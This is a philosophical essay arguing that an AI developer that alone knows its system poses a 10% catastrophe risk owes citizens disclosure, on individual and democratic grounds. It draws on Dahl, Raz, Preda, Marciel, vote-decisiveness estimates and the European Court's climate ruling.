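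Sandman argues for volunteering information even when it has no protective use. His example is genetically modified food, which 88% of scientists but only 36% of the public considered safe, according to a 2015 report. Even if the scientists are right, he would tell people what is in the food, because they want to know and will lose trust in anyone they discover kept it from them. This is partly advice to companies about their long-term interests. He also expects labels to calm people by giving them a sense of control and choice, but the developer's announcement would give the resident neither. His point about trust applies to her more directly, since she would probably feel that the company should have told her even if she could not say what she would have done with the information.

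Millar proposed a test that does not require proof that the information is useful. He thought workers have a right to know about hazards unless whoever wants to withhold the information can show a compelling reason, which would probably have to be that telling them would cause more deaths than not telling them. He considered this very unlikely in practice. Under the same test, the developer could not defend its silence by pointing out that the resident can take no precautions. It would have to show that the news itself would do grave harm, as Sommer feared news of an unstoppable asteroid would.

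### What the developer still owes the resident

On individual grounds alone, the developer may not state or imply that the risk is 1% once it knows otherwise, and it has to correct anything it said earlier that people still rely on. No amount of public distress would excuse a lie. The developer should also volunteer the size of the risk and roughly when the danger would arise, because it is creating the danger and people are making plans around the wrong figure. This second duty is weaker because most people would gain little from the information, and a strong enough reason, such as a serious threat to public order, could outweigh it.

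The company could meet both duties with one sentence, saying that it believes its new system has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, most likely within five years of the launch. The couple could then reconsider having a child, and nobody would have deceived them.

To write a law, a legislator would also need to know what makes the system dangerous, whether other companies' systems share the fault, how the company tested for it, and what a safer design would cost. The couple need none of this to decide about a child. Steigleder's right gives a regulator reason to ask for some of this information, since somebody has to check whether the launch is justified, but it doesn't entitle the public to see the answers.

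Individual grounds also leave the company much freedom over when to disclose. If it published its one sentence the day after the launch, people could still use it to plan the next five years, but it would be too late for anyone who wanted a law to stop the launch.

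## The democratic case for disclosure

The argument for telling citizens while they can still pass a law has five steps.

1. Citizens are entitled to an equal part in making the decisions that bind them all.
2. That part is empty if they have no chance to learn the facts on which a decision turns.
3. Only a decision of this kind, such as a law, can govern the hazard.
4. The developer alone holds the facts about the hazard.
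5. So the developer must make those facts available to citizens.

No step in the democratic argument relies on self-protection. A woman of 95 who expects to die before the launch has nothing to fear from the catastrophe and no plans that it could upset, so she has almost no claim to a warning on individual grounds. But she can still vote, so the democratic argument gives her the same claim to the facts as the resident. The resident may well want a law because she is afraid of dying, but her claim would be just as strong if she cared only about her neighbours, or if she wanted the system to go ahead.

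The argument also supports disclosing good news. Suppose the law in the invented example cost 0.5 instead of 2. People who put the risk at 1% would expect a loss of 1 without the law, so they would sensibly pass it. But nine times out of ten, the company's assessment would put the risk at 0%, making the law a waste. If the company kept that result to itself, someone who wants only to be safe would have little to complain about, but someone who voted for the law would have good reason to feel cheated.

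The claims that only a law can stop the system and that only the developer knows the risk are assumptions in the invented example. In a real case, people would have to check them, and a regulator or a rival company might already know part of what the developer knows. The claims about what citizens are entitled to are moral ones and need a defence.

### Equal citizens and unequal knowledge

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagined an association whose members decide to treat one another as equally qualified to govern it, and he identified five standards its rules would need to meet. Members must be able to make their views known, have equal votes and control what goes on the agenda, and the membership must include nearly all adults. Members must also have what Dahl called enlightened understanding, meaning equal and effective opportunities, within reasonable limits of time, to learn about the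 alternative policies and their likely consequences. Dahl thought that if any standard is missing, the members are to that extent not political equals.

He anticipated the objection that members who are already equally qualified need no help to understand anything, and answered that they are equally qualified only if they have adequate opportunities to learn about the matters before them. So someone who keeps the facts from them removes the condition for their claim to govern, and can then cite their ignorance as a reason not to consult them. A developer would do this if it hid a 10% risk and then complained that the public didn't understand AI.

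Dahl's standard for the agenda is also relevant. In his example, the association's largest property owners accept free discussion and equal votes, but they want a committee of their own to decide which matters the members may vote on. No proposal that threatened the owners would reach a vote. Concealing a hazard can have the same effect without a committee, because people don't propose laws against dangers they haven't heard of.

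None of this would matter much if a few experts could govern better than everyone else. Dahl took that possibility seriously. He noted that believing in human equality doesn't rule it out, since wise rulers, whom Plato called guardians, could promise to give everyone's interests equal weight. In an extract from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl asked whether the complexity of public affairs might call for such rulers.

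*On Democracy* rejects rule by expert guardians. Even in medicine, the comparison that supporters of guardianship like best, a patient can follow the advice of a doctor who knows far more about her illness and still decide for herself whether to have the treatment. Governing also involves trading one good for another, and no science settles how much of each to give up. Finally, rulers have to be incorruptible as well as knowledgeable. A developer that hides its assessment because it trusts itself to weigh the danger against the benefits has made itself a guardian, and it would fail the test of incorruptibility because it profits from the launch.

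Dahl had worried about secrecy over weapons long before. Arms Control Wonk (2016) reprints parts of his essay on atomic energy, where he observed that democratic processes did not work well in this area and that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions of enormous importance to everyone else. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* similarly argues that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential decision a state can make, so people who care about democracy can't make it the one exception to democratic control. Neither argument depends on whether anybody could survive the bomb. But governments hold nuclear secrets on their citizens' behalf, which gives citizens an obvious claim to ask about them, whereas a company's secrets at least appear to be its own.

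### What citizens have a right to be told

Marciel's *On citizens' right to information* describes such a right in more detail than Dahl does and distinguishes it from two better-known rights. Freedom of information lets people see documents that public bodies hold. The public's right to know, in the narrow sense Marciel gives it, lets people look for whatever helps them live as they choose, so someone who wants to learn German may look up language schools. Citizens' right to information has the more limited function of making people competent to take political decisions. During the Covid pandemic, freedom of information gave people access to vaccine contracts. Citizens' right to information entitled them to help in understanding the pandemic as a whole, so that they could judge which measures to support.

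The right belongs to people with political rights, although Marciel would consider including teenagers who will soon be able to vote. On Marciel's account, they don't have to ask for anything, because somebody else has the job of finding the information citizens need and bringing it to them. This matters for hidden hazards, because a person making a freedom of information request usually has to say which document she wants, and a resident can't name an assessment she has never heard of.

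Citizens need "democratically relevant information", which Marciel defines roughly as the information that would best update their political knowledge. Whether information counts depends on the decisions citizens face, not on their curiosity. It need not be about politics, since the science of climate change qualifies, and it can become relevant overnight, as information about coronaviruses did in 2019. What citizens need to know also depends on what one expects of voters. The economist Schumpeter thought that voters should only choose between competing elites, so they would need to know little more than how able each elite is. Other theorists expect voters to weigh the reasons for and against each policy, so voters would need to hear those reasons. Marciel does not choose between these views. The developer's assessment would probably be relevant under either, because even Schumpeter's voters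 would want to know if their government had let a company run a 10% risk of catastrophe.

Marciel offers several justifications for the right to information, and two of them bear directly on the resident. One is that her right to vote is worth little without it, because a choice isn't fully her own if she had no fair chance to find out what she was choosing. Marciel requires only that citizens have this chance, so a citizen who ignores the news has no grounds for complaint.

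Every citizen also has an interest in her fellow citizens being well informed. The laws that govern her come from a large body of people over whom she has hardly any influence, and she can suffer badly if they choose in ignorance. Suppose the company sent the resident a private letter giving the true figure. It would have met its duties to her as an individual, since she could plan and nobody would have deceived her. But her neighbours would go on voting as if the risk were 1%, so she would still have a complaint as a citizen, which individual grounds cannot explain.

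The main duties fall on journalists, who should tell citizens what they need to know, and on the state, which should create the conditions for good journalism. Marciel regards journalists' duties as moral ones, so a reader couldn't sue a newspaper for missing a story. He counts anyone committed to informing citizens as a journalist, whether or not a newspaper employs them. However, journalists cannot report a figure that no one outside the company has seen, even if the state funds excellent newspapers.

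Marciel also briefly mentions other duties. People who have democratically relevant information but no large audience should take it to journalists, as whistleblowers do, and nobody should hinder citizens from getting it. An engineer who has read the assessment fits the description of a whistleblower well, but the company doesn't, because it can reach an audience whenever it likes. The company would more clearly break the duty not to hinder citizens if it threatened to sue the engineer. It is harder to say whether keeping quiet also counts as hindering, and Marciel admits that the connection between these duties and the right still needs a lot of clarification.

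### Human beings and citizens

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) examines two arguments for a right to know what the government knows. One is that access to government information is a human right, because people need some information to make their own choices and governments in modern societies hold much of it. The European Court of Human Rights moved towards this view in 2013, when it ruled that a Belgrade organisation was entitled to classified material from Serbia's intelligence agency.

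It is hard to say how much information this right covers. People disagree about whether they need to see diplomatic cables or a minister's medical records to make their own choices, and Mokrosinska concludes that national law has to settle the matter. The Serbian case fits her account, because the country's own information commissioner had already ordered the agency to release the material. The human rights argument for disclosing hazards is closer to the individual grounds than to the democratic ones, because it starts from a person's capacity to run her own life, which she has whether or not she is a citizen of any country.

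Mokrosinska's other argument starts from citizenship. In a representative democracy, citizens are like clients who appoint someone to act for them. They can hold their representatives to account, and they have also authorised those representatives to rule them. She distinguishes these two relations.

Accountability supports a right to know, because citizens cannot judge their representatives' actions without knowing what they did and why. Some writers invoke accountability only where they suspect abuse. Others, including the legal philosopher Waldron, think citizens can demand an account without suspecting anything, because government is the citizens' business and officials conduct it in their name.

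Authorisation seems to support the same right, since people can hardly agree to something they know nothing about. But Mokrosinska argues that citizens authorise a power to make decisions within limits they have set, and that these decisions bind them even if they don't know about each one. She defends some state secrets on this basis. To avoid her objection, the democratic case should therefore rest on accountability.

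The need for accountability supports the claim that citizens have no real part in a decision if they do not know the facts. Suppose legislators learn in confidence that a risk is 10% and decide against a law to reduce it. Voters who still believe the risk is 1% will think the decision was sensible and may re-elect them for it, without knowing that the risk they accepted was 10%.

### From governments to a private company

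None of this shows that a private company owes citizens anything. Dahl wrote about the opportunities and institutions that a democracy needs, and Mokrosinska about information held by government. Accountability can't simply extend to the developer, because citizens never appointed it and it doesn't act in their name. Marciel mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Bovens that private bodies might have to disclose information that is crucial to people as citizens. But the examples given include art collections, national events, sports and news, which are very different from a company's unpublished safety assessment.

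American law requires many companies to disclose risks, but for the sake of investors rather than citizens. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, must report risks that matter to investors. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Some people think it is enough to consider investors' interests, since a company that harms others will eventually pay for it in fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Others think companies should also report risks to the people their activities affect, even if the company loses no money. This second view would help the resident, but only as someone a company might harm, not as a citizen. A rule for registered companies also doesn't apply to a developer that hasn't registered.

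The missing premise is that a company must disclose the facts about a risk if it both imposes the risk on the public and is the only one that knows how large it is. Neither condition is enough alone. A passing scientist who notices a factory's leak may be the only person who knows about it, but she didn't create the danger. A haulage firm endangers everyone on the road, but anybody can look up the accident figures, so voters who want stricter rules for lorries don't need the firm's help. The developer meets both conditions. By preparing to launch, it gives citizens a question they would not otherwise have had to answer, and by withholding the assessment it stops them from answering it properly. It can't reasonably call the risk a private matter after exposing everyone to it. The public could set up a regulator to extract the information, and a good one could do much of the work, but people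 are unlikely to demand a regulator for a danger they think is small.

At least one developer already accepts much of the argument. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for US federal law, says that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, rather than "private companies acting alone". OpenAI also wrote that the public needs reliable information about how companies develop and test these systems. It acknowledged that policymakers have limited visibility into one of the risks that worries it most, AI that speeds up AI development.

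The proposals in the blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* give citizens and their representatives less than these principles suggest. Developers would publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks, with redactions to protect security and trade secrets. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate the most capable systems before release, but it could only recommend changes, not block a launch. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that a developer would write its own report and decide what to leave out. The annual audit would not catch omissions, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. If the Center missed its deadline, the company could launch anyway. Khan notes that eight days after the blueprint's release, another developer, Anthropic,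 proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

A blueprint for future laws doesn't commit OpenAI to any present duty, and the company could consistently say that its obligations will begin when Congress creates them. But it would find silence harder to justify, because if the public needs reliable information about frontier AI so that evidence can inform policy, that information surely includes a developer's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

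### Elections that bind ignorant voters

One objection to the claim that citizens need the facts is that elections bind people even when the voters know almost nothing. Zwolinski's *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* compares voters with patients. A patient's consent counts only if she knows her options and something about what they involve, but a vote counts even if the voter couldn't name the other candidate. Zwolinski finds this puzzling, because political decisions authorise force and affect people other than the voter, so one might expect a higher standard for voting. If the standard isn't higher, democracy seems able to function without informed citizens, and the developer takes nothing essential from them by keeping quiet.

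The objection moves too quickly from what makes a decision binding to how people may treat those who make it. A football referee's decision stands even if a player tricked him into it, because the game couldn't continue otherwise, but players still aren't allowed to trick referees. Similarly, a vote taken in ignorance may have to stand even though the company that kept the voters ignorant may have wronged them. Marciel makes a related distinction between a voter who could have informed herself and one who could not. The voter who can't name the other candidate could have found out, but the resident couldn't have found the developer's figure, even with great effort.

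Why would it be wrong to keep voters ignorant if their votes count anyway? People who value democracy for its results answer differently from people who value it for the equal standing it gives citizens. Dahl valued it for both reasons, since he thought that democracies prevent cruel rule, protect people's interests and tend to be richer, and also that only a democracy could achieve a high degree of political equality.

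For someone who cares about results, an ignorant electorate's decision should usually stand because the alternatives to elections are worse. Information is then valuable to the extent that it improves decisions, and researchers disagree about how much it does. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, describe a long tradition of research that began by arguing that voters' ignorance undermines the case for electing rulers in order to hold them to account. Some later researchers replied that voters use cues instead. A voter who knows nothing about pensions might follow her trade union's advice. Somin, in Cato Unbound's *Do Voters Know Enough to Make Good Decisions on Important Issues?* (2013), accepts that ignorant voters sometimes choose well but argues that ignorance makes democracy perform much worse.

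According to the theory of cues, voters can follow a union's position on pensions because somebody at the union has read the pension proposals. They cannot rely on cues in the same way about the developer's assessment if only the company has seen the figure. The unions, the newspapers, the parties and the scientists who advise them then all believe that the risk is 1%, and a voter who follows any of them will be wrong too. So even someone who thinks that voters generally get by without much knowledge has a strong reason to want this fact made public.

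But this reason depends on what disclosure achieves. If polls showed that most people would oppose a law whatever the risk, publishing the risk figure would achieve nothing, and a person who cared only about results would see no democratic reason to do it. She might even prefer secrecy if she expected a frightened public to ban a system that was worth its risk. Her case for disclosure also depends on voters being able to change what happens, and one voter alone almost never can.

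People who value equal standing think citizens should settle their disagreements without anyone's judgement counting for more than anyone else's. For them, this explains both why a vote binds the losers and why the developer may not hide its assessment. A vote binds the losers because of how citizens reached the decision, whether or not it was good. Mokrosinska quotes the philosopher Viehoff making this point about procedures that treat people as equals. If the losers obeyed only when they approved of the outcome, the disagreement would start again. While the developer hides its assessment, a few executives decide what everyone else will vote on and what they will believe when they vote, and no fair procedure gave them that power.

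Even if everyone outside the company is equally ignorant, there is still an inequality, because the executives are citizens too and they know what the rest do not. If nobody knew that the risk was 10%, the public would be just as badly informed and just as likely to choose wrongly, but nobody would have gained power over anyone else. A person who cares about results would regard the two situations as equally bad, and would want the company to look for dangers it hasn't yet found. Equal standing gives a clear reason to share what the company knows, but a less obvious reason to investigate. It would still rule out avoiding an assessment just to have nothing to disclose, since that would also be a way of controlling what voters can learn.

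The two views also differ over disclosures that the public ignores. Suppose the company published its assessment publicly, in language anyone could follow, and people took no interest. Someone who cares about results would think publishing it had achieved little, but someone who cares about equal standing would think the company had done most of what it owed, because citizens had the chance to learn the size of the risk and decided for themselves what to do with that information.

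## Whether one citizen's lack of influence defeats the democratic case

A citizen who has read the developer's assessment can vote for a law to stop the system, but the law will almost certainly pass or fail whatever she does. If the resident has no claim to a warning because she can't stop the system alone, the voter seems to have no claim to the facts, since she can't pass a law alone. The resident and the voter may even be the same person, with hardly more power over the outcome in one role than in the other. On this objection, the democratic argument looked stronger than the individual one only because its steps referred to "citizens" in the plural.

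Raz's theory of rights makes the problem harder. He holds that an interest gives rise to a right only if the corresponding duty would make a significant difference to that interest, and telling one voter the truth makes almost no difference to any of that voter's interests.

### What one vote can do

Suppose citizens vote directly on a law that would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that the catastrophe would kill all 300 million people in the country. This law is much weaker than the one in the invented example, which would remove the whole risk. If each voter has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, the resident's vote for the law lowers her own risk of death by 0.0000001 × 0.001, or one in ten billion, which is probably less than her risk of being killed crossing the road to the polling station.

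One in ten million is a realistic chance of one vote deciding a close contest in a large country. A vote decides the result only if the other votes tie. If 100 million people vote and forecasters expect the law's support to fall between 45% and 55%, with every total equally likely, there are about ten million possible totals and only one of them is a tie. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimated that a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a one in ten million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, while the average American voter had a one in 60 million chance.

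The chance of a tie shrinks very quickly when one side is ahead. If polls show 55% support for the law, with a typical error of one percentage point, that chance is about one in 700 billion.

### The benefit to other people

The resident's vote protects everyone else as well as her. It lowers the risk of death by one in ten billion for each of 300 million people, which saves 0.03 lives in expectation, the same as a 3% chance of saving a stranger's life. Few people could do more good with a spare hour.

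The size of the country doesn't change this figure. In a country with a hundredth of the population and an equally close vote, each voter would be a hundred times as likely to decide the result, but the law would protect a hundredth as many people, so the expected benefit would still be 0.03 lives. The objector is therefore wrong to infer that a vote is worth nothing because it has only a tiny chance of deciding the result, since a larger population lowers that chance but also increases the number of people the law protects.

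The developer's figure accounts for those 0.03 lives only if it changes what the resident does. If she would have supported the law anyway, it adds nothing. If she would have stayed at home, it adds 0.03, and if she would have voted against the law, it adds about 0.06, because a voter who changes sides shifts the margin by two.

However, if the duty rested on this benefit, the developer would owe citizens the facts before a close vote but almost nothing before a one-sided one. With support at 55%, for example, her vote would save less than a millionth of a life. The developer can also cause the one-sidedness. If most people oppose the law because they think the risk is 1%, the developer's silence makes each vote worthless, and it could then use that worthlessness to excuse its silence.

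The company makes one decision, whether to publish, that affects all 300 million people, so the benefit should be measured across all of them together rather than one voter at a time. If publication raised the chance that the law passes from zero to 25%, it would save 75,000 lives in expectation and lower the resident's own risk of death by one in 4,000, which is 2.5 million times as much as her own vote could. This also meets Raz's condition, because the duty requires publication, and publication makes a significant difference to her safety.

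The resident's own safety therefore gives her a reason to want the assessment published, even though she can do nothing with it herself. But this is mainly a reason to tell other people, since she would be almost exactly as safe if the company told everyone except her. This reason also doesn't support a claim to the facts for a citizen who has little to fear, such as the woman of 95, or for one who would vote against the law whatever the risk. If these citizens have such a claim, it must rest on something other than the effect on their safety.

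### Standing without influence

Suppose an election office stops sending a ballot to one woman because the contests in her district are never close. Even though her vote would not have changed any result, she would have a serious complaint, and showing her the margins would not answer it. If a lack of influence excused keeping the facts from a voter, it would also excuse keeping the ballot from her. The same reasoning would apply to each of the other voters in turn until nobody could vote.

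An objector can reply that the election office singles out one woman, while the developer's silence leaves 300 million people in the same position. That is true of the public, but the executives are in a different position. Each executive's vote has as little influence as the resident's, but their decision whether to publish can change the law's chance of passing by 25 percentage points, 2.5 million times the influence of a vote.

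Unequal influence over a vote isn't always objectionable. A newspaper columnist may sway thousands of votes, but does so by giving readers something they can consider and reject. Executives who conceal a hazard withhold something voters would have considered, and voters cannot reject an influence they don't know about. Equal standing doesn't require that any citizen have much power over the result, so a citizen's tiny chance of deciding the vote doesn't defeat the democratic case for disclosure.

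Raz's theory shows that this reply needs a further premise. He says the claim "I have a right to have my interest taken into account" amounts to saying "I too am a person." He thinks this assertion of status is so abstract that nothing very concrete about how to treat people follows from it without further premises. Citizens' standing therefore can't settle by itself what a company must publish. The further premise has to be that the developer both creates the risk and is alone in knowing its size.

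Raz also separates rights that matter for what they bring from rights that matter in themselves. His son's interest in having a right to education justifies that right only because the right will serve the boy's interest in being educated. On Raz's account, a right is fundamental if the holder's interest in having it is valuable in itself. If a say in the law is like the right to education, a citizen whose say brings her nothing loses nothing when somebody empties it of content. A defender of equal standing therefore has to hold that having a say is valuable in itself. The ballot paper example supports this, because the woman still has a complaint when voting no longer has any benefit. But the example will not convince someone who thinks her anger is only a useful habit that stops officials from cheating when votes do count.

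### What people can do together

The resident's inability to pass a law alone doesn't show that citizens cannot pass one together. Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, starts from a newspaper's claim that Britain has a moral duty to offer safety to more people fleeing conflict. No individual, not even the Prime Minister, could carry out that duty alone. The United Kingdom can, because it has a procedure for making decisions, including Parliament, the ministries and the courts, that gives people roles in carrying them out. Its members contribute to the procedure through votes, petitions and evidence. Collins calls a group like this a collective. Conservatives in Britain and America share goals and tend to work together, but they have no common procedure for making decisions, so Collins classes them as a coalition and argues that they can't have duties as a group.

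The voters of a democratic state belong to a collective, unlike townspeople who merely live under the same danger. But the voters' ability to deal with the hazard depends on what they know. A man who doesn't know the combination to a safe can in one sense open it, because he can turn the dial to every number, but nobody would rely on him to do it. Similarly, citizens who think the risk is 1% could pass the law, but they have no reason to.

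Collins's theory suggests another reason to inform each citizen, although it concerns duties rather than information. When a collective has a duty, Collins argues, each member has a duty to act within her role with a view to the collective doing what it should. If the state has a duty to protect people from catastrophe, the resident has a small duty of her own, perhaps to take the danger into account when she votes. She has this duty even if she can't make the difference alone, just as a member of a search party must help look for a missing child even if the others will probably find the child without her. By keeping the assessment secret, the company prevents her from doing her part.

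A group may be able to act even if some of its members are uninformed, which weakens the reply from joint ability. If 40% of voters already support the law, it will pass once another 11% learn the facts, even if the rest never do. In a representative system, informing a few hundred legislators might be enough. *Group rights and shared interests* (Preda, 2013) illustrates joint action with people lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where each person's effort is necessary. Each of them therefore has to know when to lift, whereas an election can do without almost any particular voter. Joint ability is a good reason to inform enough people, but it doesn't explain why the resident has a complaint if she is not among them.

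### Raz's collective right

A collective right may fill this gap, because it doesn't depend on any one member being necessary. Raz sets three conditions for such a right in a passage from *The Morality of Freedom* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

1. An aspect of the interest of human beings justifies holding some person or persons to be under a duty.
2. The interests are those that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, and the right is to that public good because it serves their interest as members.
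3. No single member's interest in the public good is sufficient by itself to justify holding another person to be under a duty.

A good is public for a group if it is available to every member and one member's use leaves no less for the others. The developer's figure isn't necessarily a public good, because the company could send it to the resident in a private letter. An informed electorate is a public good, because the better-informed laws it leads to apply to everyone in the country, and one person's benefit from them leaves no less for anyone else. Citizens have an interest in this good as citizens, whatever their age or health, so the second condition seems to hold.

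The third condition also holds for most of what the company knows. The resident's own interest in how the company tested the system, or in what a safer design would cost, is far too small to oblige the company to publish anything, but the shared interest of everyone who will live under the law may be large enough. Her interests in planning her life and in not being deceived may alone be enough to require the one-sentence warning that the company owes her as an individual. In that case, the collective right covers only the fuller facts needed for lawmaking, not the warning.

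If citizens have a collective right to the facts, the one-voter objection fails. The objector points out that one citizen can do little with the facts, so her interest in them is not enough to oblige the company to disclose them. But a collective right requires that no single member's interest be enough, so this can't also be a reason to deny that the right exists.

Raz's theory has an awkward result of its own, because he says that the existence and strength of a collective right depend on the size of the group. Citizens of a country of 300,000 would then have a weaker right to the facts than citizens of a country of 300 million, although the danger to each of them is the same and they are no less entitled to govern themselves. This may not matter much in practice. A network of walkways costs a city a great deal, but publishing a document costs little however many people read it. A small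 country's shared interest could easily be enough to justify the right, unless publication would give away something valuable or dangerous.

Adding up small interests can also produce rights that nobody should have. If 300 million people are mildly curious about the chief executive's divorce, their combined curiosity could be enough to give them a right to hear about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers distrust this part of Raz's view, because people usually value rights as a protection against being outnumbered. Raz's second condition rules out a right to hear about the divorce, because people don't want to hear about it as members of a group that makes laws. But the condition can do this only if the interests people have as citizens are special. The collective right therefore depends on the democratic ground and could not replace it.

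### Whether a shared interest can ground a right

Preda denies that a collective right of Raz's sort can exist. Such a right relies on the idea that sharing an interest makes up for its weakness in each person, which Preda interprets in two ways. On the first, sharing makes the interest itself more important. Preda finds this implausible and compares it with an orchestra in which every instrument plays the same note, which only makes the note louder. On the second, each interest stays as weak as it was, but protecting all of them does more good than protecting one.

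Preda finds this second reading more plausible and accepts, for the sake of argument, that it can justify a duty. It may be right, for example, to save many people from paralysis rather than save one person's life, although that person has more to lose than any of the others. But a duty need not correspond to a right. Interest theorists such as Raz believe that rights come first and explain duties. If they must add up everyone's interests to show that the developer has a duty, and then infer the public's right from that duty, the right does not explain the duty.

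Preda also asks who would hold the right. No single person's interest is likely to justify rules against air pollution, yet most people would say that each person, rather than the population jointly, has a right to clean air. A jointly held right would also be odd. If exactly those people whose interests support it hold it together, each of them is necessary, so the right should disappear when one leaves and should not extend to anyone who joins. An electorate changes every day, as some voters die and others come of age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that each change of membership makes a different group, but doubts that this matters as long as the members' interests stay much the same.

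In Preda's view, shared interests lead either to a bundle of individual rights or to a right held by the group as a separate entity, whose interests may conflict with those of its members. The encyclopedia defends a position between the two, in which individuals hold a right together without forming a separate entity that holds it. The members' own moral standing supports the right, so nobody has to believe that the public is a kind of person.

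Preda does not object to attributing rights to groups that can make decisions. On the will theory of rights, which Preda calls the choice theory, a group can hold a right if it has a coherent way of choosing. Women and travellers have no such procedure, so Preda concludes that they have no moral rights as groups, though their members have many. A state does have such a procedure, so citizens organised as a state might have a right to the assessment even if "the public" can't.

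Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, offers a simpler way to give each citizen a right. A parent who cares for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support from the government, based on the child's interest as well as the parent's. Morauta thinks the right belongs to the parent even though the parent's interest alone might not have been enough to justify it. Similarly, each citizen could have her own right that the company publish, partly because publication benefits everyone else. Raz would resist this, since on Morauta's reading he requires the right-holder's own interest to be sufficient. But Raz allows that journalists have a right to protect their sources mainly because it is useful to the public, so his view is closer to Morauta's than it seems.

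If one resident had a right to have a hazard published, she would have a right over what the whole country hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a single person has a right that his nation govern itself. He would have a right over his fellow citizens' lives that they lacked, which seems intolerable. The problem disappears if every citizen has the same right. The resident could then insist on publication, but only because any other citizen could too.

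The three positions disagree much more about the kind of right involved than about whether the developer has a duty. Raz and Morauta both allow many people's interests to support a duty that one person's interest could not, and Preda is willing to grant this too. A duty to inform citizens therefore need not fail just because each of them can do so little.

### Who may complain

The disagreement matters more when the company has kept its secret and somebody wants to object. If each citizen has her own right, the company's silence wrongs each of them separately, and any of them can demand an explanation on her own behalf. If they hold one right together, a citizen can protest as one of the people wronged, but she can't settle the matter with the company for a payment to herself. If the right belongs to the state, the state is the proper complainant, and a citizen has to persuade her government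 to act, which would be of little use to her if the government had helped to keep the secret.

One case supports the view that each person holds at least part of the right individually. Suppose the company publishes its assessment but pays to keep it out of one small town. The rest of the country reads it, debates it and passes the law. The electorate as a whole was well informed, and the townspeople are as safe as everyone else. If the right to an informed electorate is purely joint, it is hard to explain what the townspeople have lost. They could reasonably say that the company left them out of a decision that was as much theirs as anyone's, even if their votes would not have changed the result.

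Courts face a practical version of this question when a danger threatens everybody. The leading example is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in April 2024. An association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The European Convention on Human Rights lets people bring a case only if they claim to be victims of a violation. It does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring in the general interest.

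The Court observed that climate change puts everyone at risk to some degree, so an ordinary test would let virtually anybody sue. It therefore set an "especially high" threshold, requiring individuals to show intense exposure and a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm were absent or inadequate. None of the four women reached it. Three described their difficulties during heatwaves and supplied medical records, but the Court found that they had no critical condition that the measures available in Switzerland, or reasonable precautions of their own, could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

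The Court allowed the association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, to bring its case. The association had to be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely representative of them, but its members did not have to qualify as victims themselves. The Court reasoned that an association is sometimes the only way for citizens facing very complex administrative decisions to defend their interests effectively. It then ruled that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life.

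The judgment shows that a legal system can refuse to hear individuals because a danger is too widely shared and still let someone complain on their behalf. But it gives less support to a collective right than it seems to. The Court held that the association could not itself be a victim, since an association has no health to lose, but let it sue as a representative. The rights at stake were individual rights to protection from serious harm, and letting the association sue added no new right. This is much closer to Preda's bundle of individual rights than to Raz's right held in common.

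The right in this case also can't rest on the majority's entitlement to decide, because it can be enforced against the result of a referendum and so limits what a majority may do. Swiss voters had rejected a revised climate law in June 2021. The government argued that they had objected to the proposed methods and not to the goal, but the Court thought that the vote had left a gap in the law either way, and it counted the gap against Switzerland.

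Some of the Court's test would be easier for the resident to meet than it was for the Swiss women, because their ability to take precautions counted against them and she can take none. But the Court accepts claims about future harm only in exceptional cases, and it requires "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the violation is likely to happen to the applicant. The resident's best evidence would be the company's unpublished assessment.

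The Court restated that a state must give people access to essential information that lets them assess risks to their health and lives, and that the public must have access to the conclusions of relevant studies. If a threat is imminent, the Court has in some cases also required authorities to release at once any information that would help people prevent or limit the harm, a rule that serves people who can protect themselves. For climate policy, authorities must publish the information they hold that matters for making and carrying out the relevant rules, and must have procedures for taking the public's views into account. This requirement serves people who want to influence the law.

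The Court faulted Switzerland for gaps in its climate legislation, not for withholding information from the public, so its decision did not rest on these statements. The statements also bind states, not companies. The duty concerning climate rules covers information that public authorities already hold, which would not include an assessment that a developer had shown to nobody. A lawyer could argue that the broader duty to provide essential information requires a government to obtain such an assessment, but the Court did not have to decide that.

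## Whether citizens together can act, and who is left out

A law to stop the developer's system could fail because companies lobby against it, the president vetoes it or the legislative session ends. If no such law could pass, citizens together would be as helpless as the resident is alone, and the democratic ground for disclosure might fail for the same reason as the self-protection ground. Even if a law could pass, most of the people the catastrophe would reach have no vote on it.

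### How much power citizens need

If the company publishes its 10% figure and, after months of public debate, the people's representatives vote the law down, citizens still get what the democratic argument says they are owed, because they learned the facts and decided to run the risk. The duty to disclose should not depend on whether the law will pass, because its opponents need the facts as much as its supporters do, and because a company could otherwise escape the duty by lobbying until the law was hopeless.

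The democratic argument therefore requires only that citizens have a real opportunity to decide. Some body must have legal power over the company, citizens must be able to influence that body without much danger to themselves, there must still be time to act, and the decision must be able to affect the hazard. These are matters of degree. A parliament that usually spends a year on a bill but can act within a month after a public outcry gives citizens a real opportunity, but the right to petition a king who never reads petitions does not.

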